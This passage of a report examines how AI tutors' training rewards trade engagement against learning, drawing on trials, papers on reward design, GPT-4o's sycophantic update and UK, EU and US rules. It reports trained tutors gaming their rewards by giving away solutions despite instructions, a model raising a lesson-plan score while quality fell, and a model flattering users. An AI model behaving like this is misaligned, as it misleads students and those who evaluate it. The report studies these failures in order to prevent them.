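The report's estimate of 0.38 SD for students who completed 12 hours is probably too high, because it assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. A student who used Gemini for 11 hours probably gained something.

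### Which kinds of use the evidence favours

The best-supported use of a tutor is regular practice during lesson time on problems at the student's level. The Tennessee gains were modest, but they are consistent with two decades of trials of older mathematics software, and the students did not need the motivation to log in on their own. The evidence for this kind of practice is much stronger than the evidence for the AI that came with it.

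There is also fairly good evidence that a tutor should let students attempt a problem before it helps, and should then give hints instead of answers. The Turkish trial used random assignment to compare tutors that differed in this way, and it measured how well students worked without help. It did so only in the same session as the practice, so it is less certain how long the advantage lasts.

Teacher-led lessons with AI look promising, and in Sierra Leone they solved the problem of low use that limited the reading tutor. But this evidence comes from one trial, with a wide margin of error and results that varied between grades.

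The evidence that simply increasing minutes, problems or messages improves learning is weak. Longer practice accompanied higher exam scores in the Taipei trial, but the mastery rule in the NUMI trial made students answer many more questions without improving what they remembered a week later. The evidence on conversation is even weaker because none of these trials randomly varied how much students talked to the tutor. Developers therefore have no good basis for predicting how doubling the number of messages students send would affect learning.

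## What the system is trained to maximise, and whose goals that serves

An algorithm that chooses problems for Leila is trained to maximise a single number, its reward. If time with the tutor counts towards that reward, the reward has to weigh each minute against everything else it includes, even though nobody knows how much learning an extra minute brings.

Suppose the tutor can give her one of two problem sets. The easy set, with plenty of praise, holds her for 24 minutes and adds 3 points to her score on a later unaided test. The harder set holds her for 15 minutes and adds 5 points. The developers combine the two results using a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

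reward = w × minutes + (1 − w) × points

The easy set scores 24w + 3(1 − w) and the harder set scores 15w + 5(1 − w). The easy set scores higher when 9w is greater than 2(1 − w), which means when w is above 2/11, or about 0.18. A developer who sets w at 0.2 may believe that learning counts four times as much as time, but the algorithm will pick the easy set, which teaches less.

The units cause this, because the sets differ by nine minutes but only two points. If the program recorded time in hours, w would have to exceed 0.93 for the easy set to rank higher.

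### Why learning makes an awkward reward

By the time Leila takes the test, perhaps two weeks later, she has had other sessions and several mathematics lessons. The algorithm can't easily identify which of them helped.

Many students never take the test. If one in ten does, and the program wrongly records a gain of zero for the rest, the average gains shrink to 0.3 and 0.5 points. The program then favours the easy set once w exceeds about 0.02.

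Test scores also vary a lot between students. If their standard deviation is 20 points, a trial would need about 1,600 students per problem set to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference. If the standard deviation of time spent is 12 minutes, about 30 students per set would be enough to detect the nine-minute difference. An algorithm can therefore identify which problem sets keep students busy long before it has enough data to identify which ones teach them more.

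*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in research on training AI tutors. Frequent rewards make training easier but are easy to game, while delayed results reflect students' learning more closely but are noisy. Only 34 of the 88 studies coded for the paper measured any later outcome for the learner or the task.

Including engagement in the reward can be justified. If the easy set brought Leila back for a second session and the harder one didn't, she would gain 6 points instead of 5. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) built an algorithm that plans for both learning and continued participation. On 23 million records from 33,700 learners, it did better than competing methods on engagement, knowledge retention and final learning outcomes. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* also warns that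 tuning only for teaching quality may produce sound feedback that students don't act on.

### A Dutch tutor that learned which prompt to use

*Learning to Prompt* describes what happened when a Dutch tutoring company, Futurewhiz, let an algorithm choose its AI tutor's teaching style. Po-Chin Chang and colleagues built a router, a program that selects one of 20 prompts, or sets of instructions, for a language model to follow throughout a conversation. The company's existing prompt told the tutor to teach through questions and never reveal the answer. "Feynman" had the student explain the topic to the AI, and "Step" went through a procedure without encouragement. "Coach" gave supportive, step-by-step guidance and opened every reply with brief praise or acknowledgment.

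The router was a contextual bandit whose only inputs were the subject and topic, so it could learn that Coach worked well for French, but not that Coach worked well for a particular student.

Many students skipped the exercises after a chat, so exercise scores were too scarce to serve as the reward. Instead, GPT-5-mini marked 14 features as present or absent in each finished conversation. Human experts rated 138 conversations, and the researchers weighted each feature by its correlation with those ratings. The reward was based on the weighted sum.

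| Feature of the conversation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Student reflects on or corrects a mistake | 0.436 |
| Student's answers are mostly correct | 0.387 |
| Tutor gives gradual help and adjusts it | 0.341 |
| Student sends at least four substantive messages | 0.315 |
| Student shows understanding | 0.150 |
| Student is friendly at least twice, for example by saying thanks | 0.008 |
| Student shows curiosity | −0.161 |

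This reward, which was used to train the router, combines engagement, performance with the tutor and the tutor's own behaviour, but does not include what students can do alone. A student raises the reward about twice as much by sending four substantive messages as by showing understanding, and lowers it by asking a question out of curiosity. The experts may have given lower ratings to conversations that wandered, or the negative weight on curiosity may be due to chance, since 138 conversations are too few to estimate such a small correlation reliably.

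Training began with a language model playing simulated students, who were motivated, mediocre or unmotivated teenagers. The program added hidden notes to the unmotivated student's instructions, such as "be confused and reply in a single short line". In this simulation, the router's conversations scored 0.694 on average, compared with about 0.64 to 0.65 for two fixed prompts.

In March and April 2026 the team tried a more lightly trained version of the router on real high school students, randomly assigning them to either the router or the company's existing prompt. They analysed 656 conversations with 359 students. The router used its top-ranked prompt 80% of the time and otherwise drew one at random, with higher-ranked prompts more likely to be chosen. It retrained on new conversations as they came in.

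The router at first favoured Feynman, which had done well in the simulation, then moved to Coach as data from real students accumulated. Coach conversations scored 0.622 on average, against 0.558 for Feynman and 0.568 for the company's prompt. With only 45 Coach conversations, Coach's lead over Feynman was statistically significant but its lead over the company's prompt was not.

| | Company's fixed prompt | Router, top-ranked prompt | Router, random draw |
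|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations followed by practice exercises | 19.6% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| Accuracy on those exercises | 71.4% | 75.3% | 64.3% |

The 28.1% is weak evidence that variety helps, because random draws made up only about a fifth of the router's conversations and a few students could account for the difference. The only significance test the researchers report for practice combines both router modes and shows no significant difference (20.8% against 19.6%, p = 0.76). Accuracy, measured only for students who chose to practise, did not differ significantly either. Random draws had the highest rate of practice and the lowest accuracy. The extra students who practised may have been less prepared, but the numbers are too small to tell.

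The router did not raise its own reward, which averaged 0.565 over the whole trial, compared with 0.569 for the fixed prompt. The students also took no unaided test designed to measure learning, so the trial cannot show whether they learned more or less. A proxy fails when it rises while the thing it stands for stalls or falls. The results therefore don't support citing this trial as a case of proxy failure in which an algorithm flattered teenagers to raise its score.

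The trial shows that a tutor's manner can change without anyone deciding to change it. The reward gave almost no weight to friendliness, yet the router settled on Coach, a prompt that praises students in every reply. Coach also offers gradual help, which the reward did count, so the praise may have been a side effect of selecting for that help. A developer who watched only the average score would not have noticed the change.

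Whether another result is good or bad depends on the goal. Among conversations with at least five messages, those that used the router were about three turns shorter. The researchers see this as efficiency, but the students may also have given up sooner. A company that wanted students to spend more time with the tutor would have considered shorter conversations a worse result.

### A score that rose while the teaching got worse

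*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) provides a clear case of proxy failure. The researchers tuned a model to a measure of good teaching, a score from −1 to +1 for how well a lesson plan suits a described learner. Each plan has five activities, and the AI makes five choices for each one, such as how much support to give. The score is the average of separate ratings for all 25 choices, each judged against the learner's situation at the start.

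The researchers took the plans with the lowest scores and trained an open model to score higher on them. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which had been changed, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of unchanged plans stayed the same, and a further check ruled out the switch to a different model as the cause.

As an invented example of the problem, suppose that for a beginner, close guidance scores 1, light guidance 0.5 and independent work 0. A sensible plan might have two closely guided activities, then two lightly guided ones, then one independent one, for an average score of 0.6. Five closely guided activities would average 1, because the score treats the learner as a beginner throughout, regardless of what the earlier activities taught. The trained model arrived at this solution, repeating the same choices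 in every activity.

The educators judged the plans on paper and no student used them, so the experiment measured a fall in judged quality, not in learning. The measure being maximised was derived from educational theory and was less crude than a count of minutes. Even so, it could be a reasonable way to compare ordinary plans but a bad measure to maximise.

### Training on a simulated student's success

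Some researchers reward the tutor when a student can solve a problem after the conversation. Training takes thousands of conversations, so they use language models as the students.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small tutor model this way. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem several times, and the share of correct answers was the main part of the reward. Other language models checked whether the tutor had been helpful without giving away the solution. If any of them objected, the tutor lost a penalty, λ:

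reward = share of correct answers − λ (if a judge objects)

Suppose students answer 90% of questions correctly when the tutor tells them the answer and 50% when it guides them. Without a penalty, the reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.5 for guiding, so training favours telling. A penalty of λ = 0.75 reduces the reward for telling to 0.15, so training favours guiding instead. The results followed this pattern.

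| Tutor model | Rise in the simulated student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor trained without a penalty had the highest success rate but was the worst at teaching. Tutors trained with little or no penalty also gave away the answer in pieces, such as by asking "2+3=?" as the last step, even when instructed not to.

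Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, used a simpler reward of +1 if the simulated student solved the problem within 20 turns and −1 if not. At each turn, their algorithm chose only whether the tutor would instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question. They discounted later rewards, so faster solutions were worth more. With a discount factor of 0.9, success at the third turn is worth 0.73 and success at the tenth 0.35. The reward had no penalty for giving the answer away, so it would favour a tutor that did so early. The simulated student succeeded more often with the trained tutor than with one that was only prompted, but the training conversations all concerned a single problem about average speed.

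Another approach, in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), rewards a tutor's reply if a model predicts that the student's next answer will be correct. Rewarding only correct answers would favour trivial questions, so the reward also includes a rating of teaching quality.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to make telling useless. They tested the simulated student on a new problem of the same type, with all the tutor's messages hidden, so only what the student had written could help. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

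gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 20% to 40% has a gain of 0.25. The tutor also got a fixed penalty if it made a factual error or gave the student the solution.

When the researchers removed that penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, up from 31%, although the simulated student's gain was about the same (0.23 compared with 0.25). Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The comparison uses one training run for each version.

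The reward also shaped the rest of the tutor's behaviour. In the largest model, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% of the tutor's moves to 22%, probably because they made the student write down reasoning that was useful later. Affirming remarks stayed at about 2%, since nothing in the reward depended on them. The tutor also stopped setting independent work. The benefit of letting a student try alone appears over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one. A tutor that sets no independent work could guide Leila well through every problem without finding out whether she still needs guidance.

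### What a simulated student can't show

The quality of these rewards depends on how realistic the simulated students are. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so its simulated beginner still draws on expert knowledge. According to research reviewed in *StudentSim* (2026), simulated students differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and what kinds of errors they make. Teachers also find them too attentive and emotionally flat.

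Macina and colleagues avoided some of this by using a weaker model that made real mistakes rather than simulated ones, but the model had no emotions and no human limits on memory. The test also did little to separate good tutors from bad ones. An older tutor that gave away the solution in 83% of conversations produced a gain of 0.13, while competent tutors produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29.

An attentive simulated student is especially misleading about motivation. It never closes the app after a sixth question in a row, so a tutor trained on it can't learn that real students would. The Dutch team gave their simulated students different levels of motivation, but the prompt the router chose most often still changed once real students used it.

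Simulation can still show, at little expense, that a reward encourages a tutor to give away answers. Finding out whether the resulting tutor teaches children anything requires a trial like the one in Taipei, where the algorithm's reward was also a proxy but an unaided exam tested the result.

### How approval entered GPT-4o's reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which shows how a company's checks can miss the effects of training on a proxy. OpenAI had added user ratings to the reward. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that adding them, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

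The weights matter here, as they do in Leila's example. Adding another reward is enough to reduce a good reward's influence, even if the good one is kept.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the results of the evaluations and the user trial. It began the rollout on 24 April and started to reverse it four days later.

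OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would only partly help a tutor, since students can be satisfied for months with one that does their homework. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), a study of AI programming hints, argues that prioritising immediate satisfaction may undermine the deeper learning that such tools should support.

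OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, not the result of an experiment that isolated the cause. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many AI tutors run on general models, so an update that had nothing to do with education could make a school's tutor more flattering overnight.

### When staying longer is not what the student wants

This report has so far treated learning as the goal and engagement as a proxy for it. But students also have goals, and what they do in the moment doesn't always reveal them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this with a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

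The researchers model a user of an online platform as two decision-makers: an impulsive side that reacts only to the current item, and a considered side that looks ahead and weighs the visit against other uses of the time. The impulsive side acts first, so if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one whether or not the considered side wants to. The researchers count only the considered side's benefit as the user's true benefit.

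The model is about posts and videos, but practice problems can take their place. It has four quantities:

- v is the value of a problem to Leila while she still benefits from practising.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each problem, that another one is still worth doing.
- p is the chance that a problem pulls her straight into the next, for instance because of a nearly full progress bar.

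On average, a visit then works out as follows:

problems per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when practice is still worthwhile. The second covers the time after that, when she carries on only because of the pull. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the tutor at all. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, four versions of a tutor compare like this:

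| Version of the tutor | q | p | Problems per visit | Net benefit to Leila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Practice stays worthwhile for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen Leila's visits from five problems to six. One makes her better off and the other makes her worse off, but a company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell which it has built. If the company keeps increasing the pull, her visits get longer until they reach 7.5 problems, the most she would tolerate, where her net benefit is zero. Beyond that point, she stops coming altogether.

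Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sincerely wants to help its users, so even a non-profit would make this mistake if it judged its tutor by session length. Their model shows that the mistake is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

The model also leaves out a conflict that is common in studying. Its impulsive side can only prolong a visit, but a student's impulse may be to stop early. Leila may decide at breakfast to work for 20 minutes, then want to stop after five because a problem is annoying. A joke or an easier problem that keeps her going may be just what she would have asked for at breakfast. Longer sessions are therefore even harder to interpret in a tutor than on a video site.

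### Whose goals count

Others besides Leila have a stake in how long she practises. Suppose she wants to finish in time for swimming, her father wants better marks, her school wants higher scores on the state test, and the company wants the school to renew its licence. In the example of the two problem sets, the harder set suits Leila, her father and the school because it takes less time and adds more points. The company might prefer the easy set if it expects the school to judge the program by reported minutes of use.

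The conflict is often between the others. A father may want an hour of practice every night. A school may want Leila to stick to topics on the test when she would rather know why dividing by a fraction makes a number bigger, a question for which the Dutch reward would have given her a lower score.

Adults have good reason to make some of these decisions for a child. Schools require children to learn fractions whether or not they want to, partly because a ten-year-old can't fully judge what she'll need at twenty. This justifies schools in setting the goal, but not in using any method that works. An adult who signs up for a language app has a much stronger claim to decide both the goal and the methods.

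The company's interest is the hardest to justify as an independent goal. The company needs people to use its product, and a tutor can't help anyone if nobody pays for it. But students are the ones who lose time to wasted practice, so the reward should count use only as far as it helps them. A company that disagrees could at least tell schools how much weight the reward gives to minutes of use.

### Steering, manipulation and the wish to stop

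A reasonable objection is that every teacher steers motivation. A good teacher praises a shy student, tells a joke when the class is losing focus and picks an easy problem after a bad morning. Teachers rarely announce these tactics, and few people would call them manipulative. If they are acceptable in a classroom, it seems odd to criticise software for using them.

The objection shows that influencing a student's motivation isn't wrong in itself, but not that all influence is alike. Influence becomes manipulative when it exploits a weakness in someone's judgement instead of giving them something they could accept as a reason. One rough test is whether it could be explained openly to the student. A teacher could tell Leila, "I gave you an easier problem because you seemed discouraged," but could not tell her, "I told you your friends were still practising because you hate being left out,"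 especially if the claim about her friends was false.

Unlike a software company, a teacher usually gains nothing when a student stays ten minutes longer, and can see when the student is tired. A company can test hundreds of messages on thousands of children and keep whichever brings the most back, much as Duolingo used a bandit algorithm to choose reminders. The company doesn't need to know why that message works, and the return rate doesn't show whether it was clear and helpful or made children feel guilty. Teachers have bad incentives too, such as pressure to drill for tests, but a parent can ask a teacher to explain a decision.

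The opposite worry is that protecting students from their impulses is itself disrespectful. Treating Leila's wish to stop as an impulse and her wish to learn as her real preference can justify keeping her there indefinitely. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the considered preference is the one that counts, but a program can't directly observe that preference in a real child. When Leila closes the window after 15 minutes, she may be avoiding a hard problem, or she may have decided on reflection that her history essay matters more.

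A tutor can override Leila's wishes by keeping her working, but also by locking her out after 20 minutes for her own good. A limit is less worrying when it comes from her own plan. If she chose in advance to finish with one problem like 3/4 + 1/6, the tutor can remind her once and then let her go. A teacher who requires 15 minutes of practice is being paternalistic, but openly, so Leila can object. She doesn't have that chance if a progress bar slows down near the end to keep her working and she doesn't know it.

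### Measured harm and likely harm

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned students to either a tutor tuned for engagement or one tuned for learning and then tested both groups without help. The claim that engagement-tuned AI tutors reduce learning is therefore a prediction, although parts of it have good support.

The best-supported claim is that training exploits gaps in a reward. This happened with the simulated students and the lesson plans, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits the pattern. There is also evidence from real students that some things an engagement reward might favour can hurt learning. In Turkey, students who could get answers on demand did worse on the exam, and in the geography trial the easiest questions kept more people practising at first but taught them least. But people designed both of those versions, rather than an algorithm trained to increase engagement.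 An algorithm rewarded for minutes of use would probably find something similar. How much learning students would lose is unknown, and they might lose none if the extra practice was useful.

Claims about compulsive use have less support. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Few children are likely to find it as hard to stop practising fractions as to stop watching a video feed, and a classroom lesson ends whatever the tutor does. The concern is more realistic for an app that a child uses alone at home, with streaks, points and no fixed time to stop.

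## Rules, safeguards and ways to test an intervention

Regulators have set limits on how software may influence students and what it may infer about them, although nobody has yet measured how much harm an engagement-tuned tutor does. None of the rules described here requires a company to show in a trial that students learn more.

Two cases help show where the limits are. In the first, Leila types "this is stupid, I give up", and a language model labels her as frustrated and offers an easier problem. In the second, her tablet displays the message "Don't lose your 12-day streak!" that evening.

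| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Guessing frustration from chat text | Streak reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety standards, England | Guidance, updated January 2026 | Expected, for spotting distress | Acceptable without guilt, peer pressure or threats of loss |
| Children's code, UK | In force for consumer apps and some school products | Allowed with particular care | Should not suggest that the child will lose out |
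| Ban on inferring emotion in education, EU | In force since February 2025 | Probably outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, EU | In force since February 2025 | Outside, unless serious harm is likely | Outside, unless serious harm is likely |
| High-risk duties for education, EU | Start on 2 December 2027 | Outside, unless it affects grades or placement | Outside |
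| Children's privacy rule, US | Amended in 2025 | Limits data collection, not the guess itself | No special consent needed |
| School restrictions, New York City and Los Angeles | Announced September 2026 | Blocked along with the AI tutor | Outside, if the software has no generative AI |

### England's standards for AI in schools

The product safety standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* are guidance for developers and schools, not law. In January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect a consultation with students.

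The section on manipulation rules out flattery, guilt, peer pressure and threats of loss. Leila's streak notification would probably fail because it warns her of a loss, while "Your next fractions problem is ready" would pass. Rewards have to be transparent, low-stakes and educationally justified, so a completion badge is fine but a leaderboard that turns points into social status probably isn't. The standards also prohibit developers from designing interactions to prolong use for engagement or revenue, which would cover an algorithm that gives students easy problems to lengthen sessions. They contain no other rules on difficulty adjustment and set no target success rate.

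Praise for a specific correct step fits the Department for Education's standards, but the department gives "That's a brilliant idea" as an example of flattery. It also wants products to avoid saying "I think" and using human-like characters, except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose. NUMI's "cool older sibling" manner would be hard to reconcile with that.

When a student hasn't asked for help, a tutor should start with hints and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. A program that explains the solution after any wrong answer therefore has to distinguish a real attempt from a two-second guess, and detectors often get this wrong.

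Under the standards, the department expects products to look for negative emotional cues in language or behaviour, which includes guessing at frustration like Leila's. Products should also look for spikes in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session. The purpose is to get help to a child in distress. Companies should store as little of this data as they can and use it only for that purpose, so feeding distress flags into a reminder algorithm would break the standards.

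### The UK children's code and what companies do with pupil data

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a statutory children's code that includes a standard on nudging. The standard, set out in the ICO's *Nudge techniques*, bars only nudges that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or switch off privacy protections, so it doesn't cover streak reminders. The consultation draft, the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2019), would also have barred nudging children to extend their use, but the final version left this out.

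Streaks come under a different standard, *Detrimental use of data*. In it, the ICO warns that features are likely to breach data protection law if they use personal data in a way that makes it hard for children to stop using a service. It says providers should use neutral wording when they offer children the choice to continue, without suggesting that they will lose out if they stop, and should include pause buttons that preserve progress. The ICO relies on advice from the UK's chief medical officers, who called for more research and for caution in the meantime. It does not claim that such features are proven harmful.

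The code always applies to apps that children can get for themselves. According to the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, whether it applies to a tutor supplied through a school depends on how the company uses the data. A company that acts only on the school's instructions is not covered, but one that also uses pupils' data for its own product development may be. Using data from one school's pupils to train an algorithm that chooses which reminders to send to children elsewhere looks much more like product development than a service to that school.

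Many edtech companies don't seem to know when they are legally responsible for decisions about children's data. The ICO audited 28 providers in 2024 and 2025 for *Edtech examined* (2026), and almost 70% had failed to recognise when they took on this responsibility, as Turner reports in *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data*. The audits were voluntary, so other companies may do worse.

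The ICO has committed to start work on a code for education technology, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology*. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 also require it to write a code on AI that covers children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*.

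### The EU ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban on emotion recognition in schools to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm. A webcam system that infers whether students are interested or paying attention is therefore illegal in a school. So is a system that uses biometric data to measure their motivation, because measuring motivation doesn't count as a medical use. Tiredness is a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that only detects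 fatigue.

A guess based on what Leila typed is probably legal, but the same guess based on how she typed it is not. Some doubt remains because the Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns the tone of an article, not a child's messages, and its guidelines are non-binding, as the European Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Response time is also an unclear case. The time before a whole answer reveals less about a person's movements than the rhythm of the keystrokes, but using it to infer frustration is closer to what is prohibited than using it to infer that a student is guessing.

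Whether the ban applies also depends on the setting. It covers a language app that reads emotions from a learner's face if a school requires the app, but not if the learner chose it.

### Manipulation and high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those of children. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

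The European Commission gives the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and sets personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, with lost sleep and poor school results among the possible consequences. It contrasts this with learning apps in general and with legitimate efforts to engage users. A streak reminder that takes up ten minutes of Leila's time is far below the AI Act's threshold of harm. A tutor that learned to keep a particular child playing past midnight might reach it, even if nobody intended that, because the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers effects as well as aims. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it might prohibit a misleading or aggressive message that the AI Act does not.

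The Act also requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. An amendment moved the start date of these requirements for education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Most AI tutors would avoid the duties for high-risk AI under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The draft exempts systems that adjust difficulty, give feedback or track engagement, as long as they only support learning. The same tutor becomes high-risk if a teacher uses its end-of-unit reports to set grades, or if a school uses it to decide who enters an advanced class.

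The boundary between ordinary support and high-risk use is least clear for rules about moving a student on. Letting Leila go from one fraction exercise to the next looks like ordinary support, but the draft also treats choosing a student's next "training module" as a possible high-risk use, and a long course might be built from such modules. The final guidelines may settle this.

### The United States

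The main federal rule on children's online privacy covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission proposed amending it to require a parent's consent before a company used a child's contact details or device identifiers to prompt the child to keep using a service. The final version, published in April 2025, left this requirement out, although the commission said it remained concerned about such techniques. The rule still restricts the collection of children's data, and companies may no longer keep that data indefinitely. It therefore affects the log used to count Leila's streak far more than the reminder.

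In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Such restrictions remove AI tutors that withhold answers along with those that give them away. They don't by themselves cover older practice software, which can have streaks, badges and adaptive difficulty without generative AI.

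### Designing a trial before release

England's standards come closest to requiring evidence of learning. The Department for Education expects companies to support their claims with evidence and to publish a plan for tracking a product's effect on children's development, but it lets the companies choose the measures.

To test whether evening streak reminders are worth sending, a developer could send them to a random half of the students for eight weeks while the other half use the same tutor without them. Two weeks after the reminders end, everyone takes an unaided test in class. As in the NUMI trial, some questions cover skills the students practised and others cover skills they did not. If the reminders work by adding useful practice, the reminded group's advantage should be larger on the practised skills. An equal advantage on both suggests that the reminded group was stronger to begin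 with, or that something else changed.

The test has to include students who have stopped using the tutor. If the test is given inside the app, reminders will affect who takes it. Suppose that 50 of every 100 students without reminders take the test and average 60 points. With reminders, 50 similar students take it, along with 10 less committed students who average 45. The average with reminders is then 57.5, so the reminders seem to have lowered scores by 2.5 points even though they didn't change what anyone knows.

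The developer should also set a limit on added time in advance, because extra minutes take time from sleep, play or other homework. Ten more minutes a week add up to five hours over a 30-week school year. Taryn Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of Khan Academy practice. At that rate, five hours would add about 0.02 SD. If the reminders add that much time and the test shows no gain, a developer who cares about learning has little reason to send them.

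After release, the company can leave a random 5% of students without the reminders for another term. The planning prompts in online courses raised activity for only a few weeks, and a short trial would have missed the later decline.

Before starting such a trial, a UK company also needs to agree with the school on the legal basis for using pupils' data for product development.

### How many students a trial needs

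For a test score, the number of students in each of two equal groups is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, like the one in Taipei, takes about 700 students per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 per group, because an effect one-third as large needs nine times as many students.

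Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces these sample sizes. If those scores correlate with the final test at r, the developer can multiply n by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, the requirement falls by about half, to roughly 360 and 3,200.

Assigning whole classes instead of individual students increases the required sample size further, because students who share a teacher tend to have similar scores. The sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and ρ at 0.15, the multiplier is 4.6, so the 700 students per group become about 3,200, or nearly 130 classes. A reminder sent to individual phones rarely needs to be assigned by class, but a change to how the tutor behaves in lessons may.

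If reminders add 0.05 SD, a trial with 700 students per group has only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. A trial that small could also miss a loss, so a company can't treat "no significant difference" as proof that a feature is harmless. Ruling out a loss of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 students per group, the same number needed to detect a gain of that size.

Companies test interventions on clicks partly because clicks are much easier to collect than test scores. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of students who open the app after a reminder takes about 290 students per group, and a popular app can have the result by the next morning. Detecting small changes in clicks also takes large samples, but the app already records every click, whereas each test score requires a student, a room and a wait of several weeks.

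Detecting a difference in a feature's effect between two equal halves of the students, such as beginners and the rest, takes four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size. For a difference of 0.15 SD, the trial would need 2,800 students with the feature and 2,800 without it. Checking ten subgroups gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the feature does nothing for anyone. The developer should therefore name a few subgroups in advance, starting with those the feature is most likely to fail. For a feature that guesses when students are frustrated, these would include students whose dialect the language model may misread as anger.

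Few companies can afford a large trial for every change of wording. A cheaper check is to pick a random sample of skills and give students one problem on each, a week after they practise it, with all help switched off. This misses students who have left, but it measures learning much more directly than clicks do. The company can then save full trials for features that affect every lesson.

### Safeguards inside the product

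Fading help is the common safeguard with the best evidence. In *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving* (2010), Ron Salden, Vincent Aleven and colleagues compared versions of an older geometry tutor in a laboratory and a classroom. Students learned more when the tutor replaced worked examples with problems as each student's understanding grew than when it did so on a fixed schedule. For Leila, the tutor might rewrite both fractions in the first problem, one in the second and none in the third. Within each problem, it can still start with a hint and add more help if she is stuck, as England's standards recommend.

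Indirect evidence supports giving teachers control over an AI tutor. In Sierra Leone, lessons that teachers planned around Gemini raised scores, though the trial didn't isolate the effect of teacher control. Using that control also takes skill, because when middle school teachers wrote instructions for their own chatbots, the replies often didn't serve the intended teaching purpose. Teachers probably need a few settings with clear effects, such as the hint policy and the time limit, more than a blank box for instructions.

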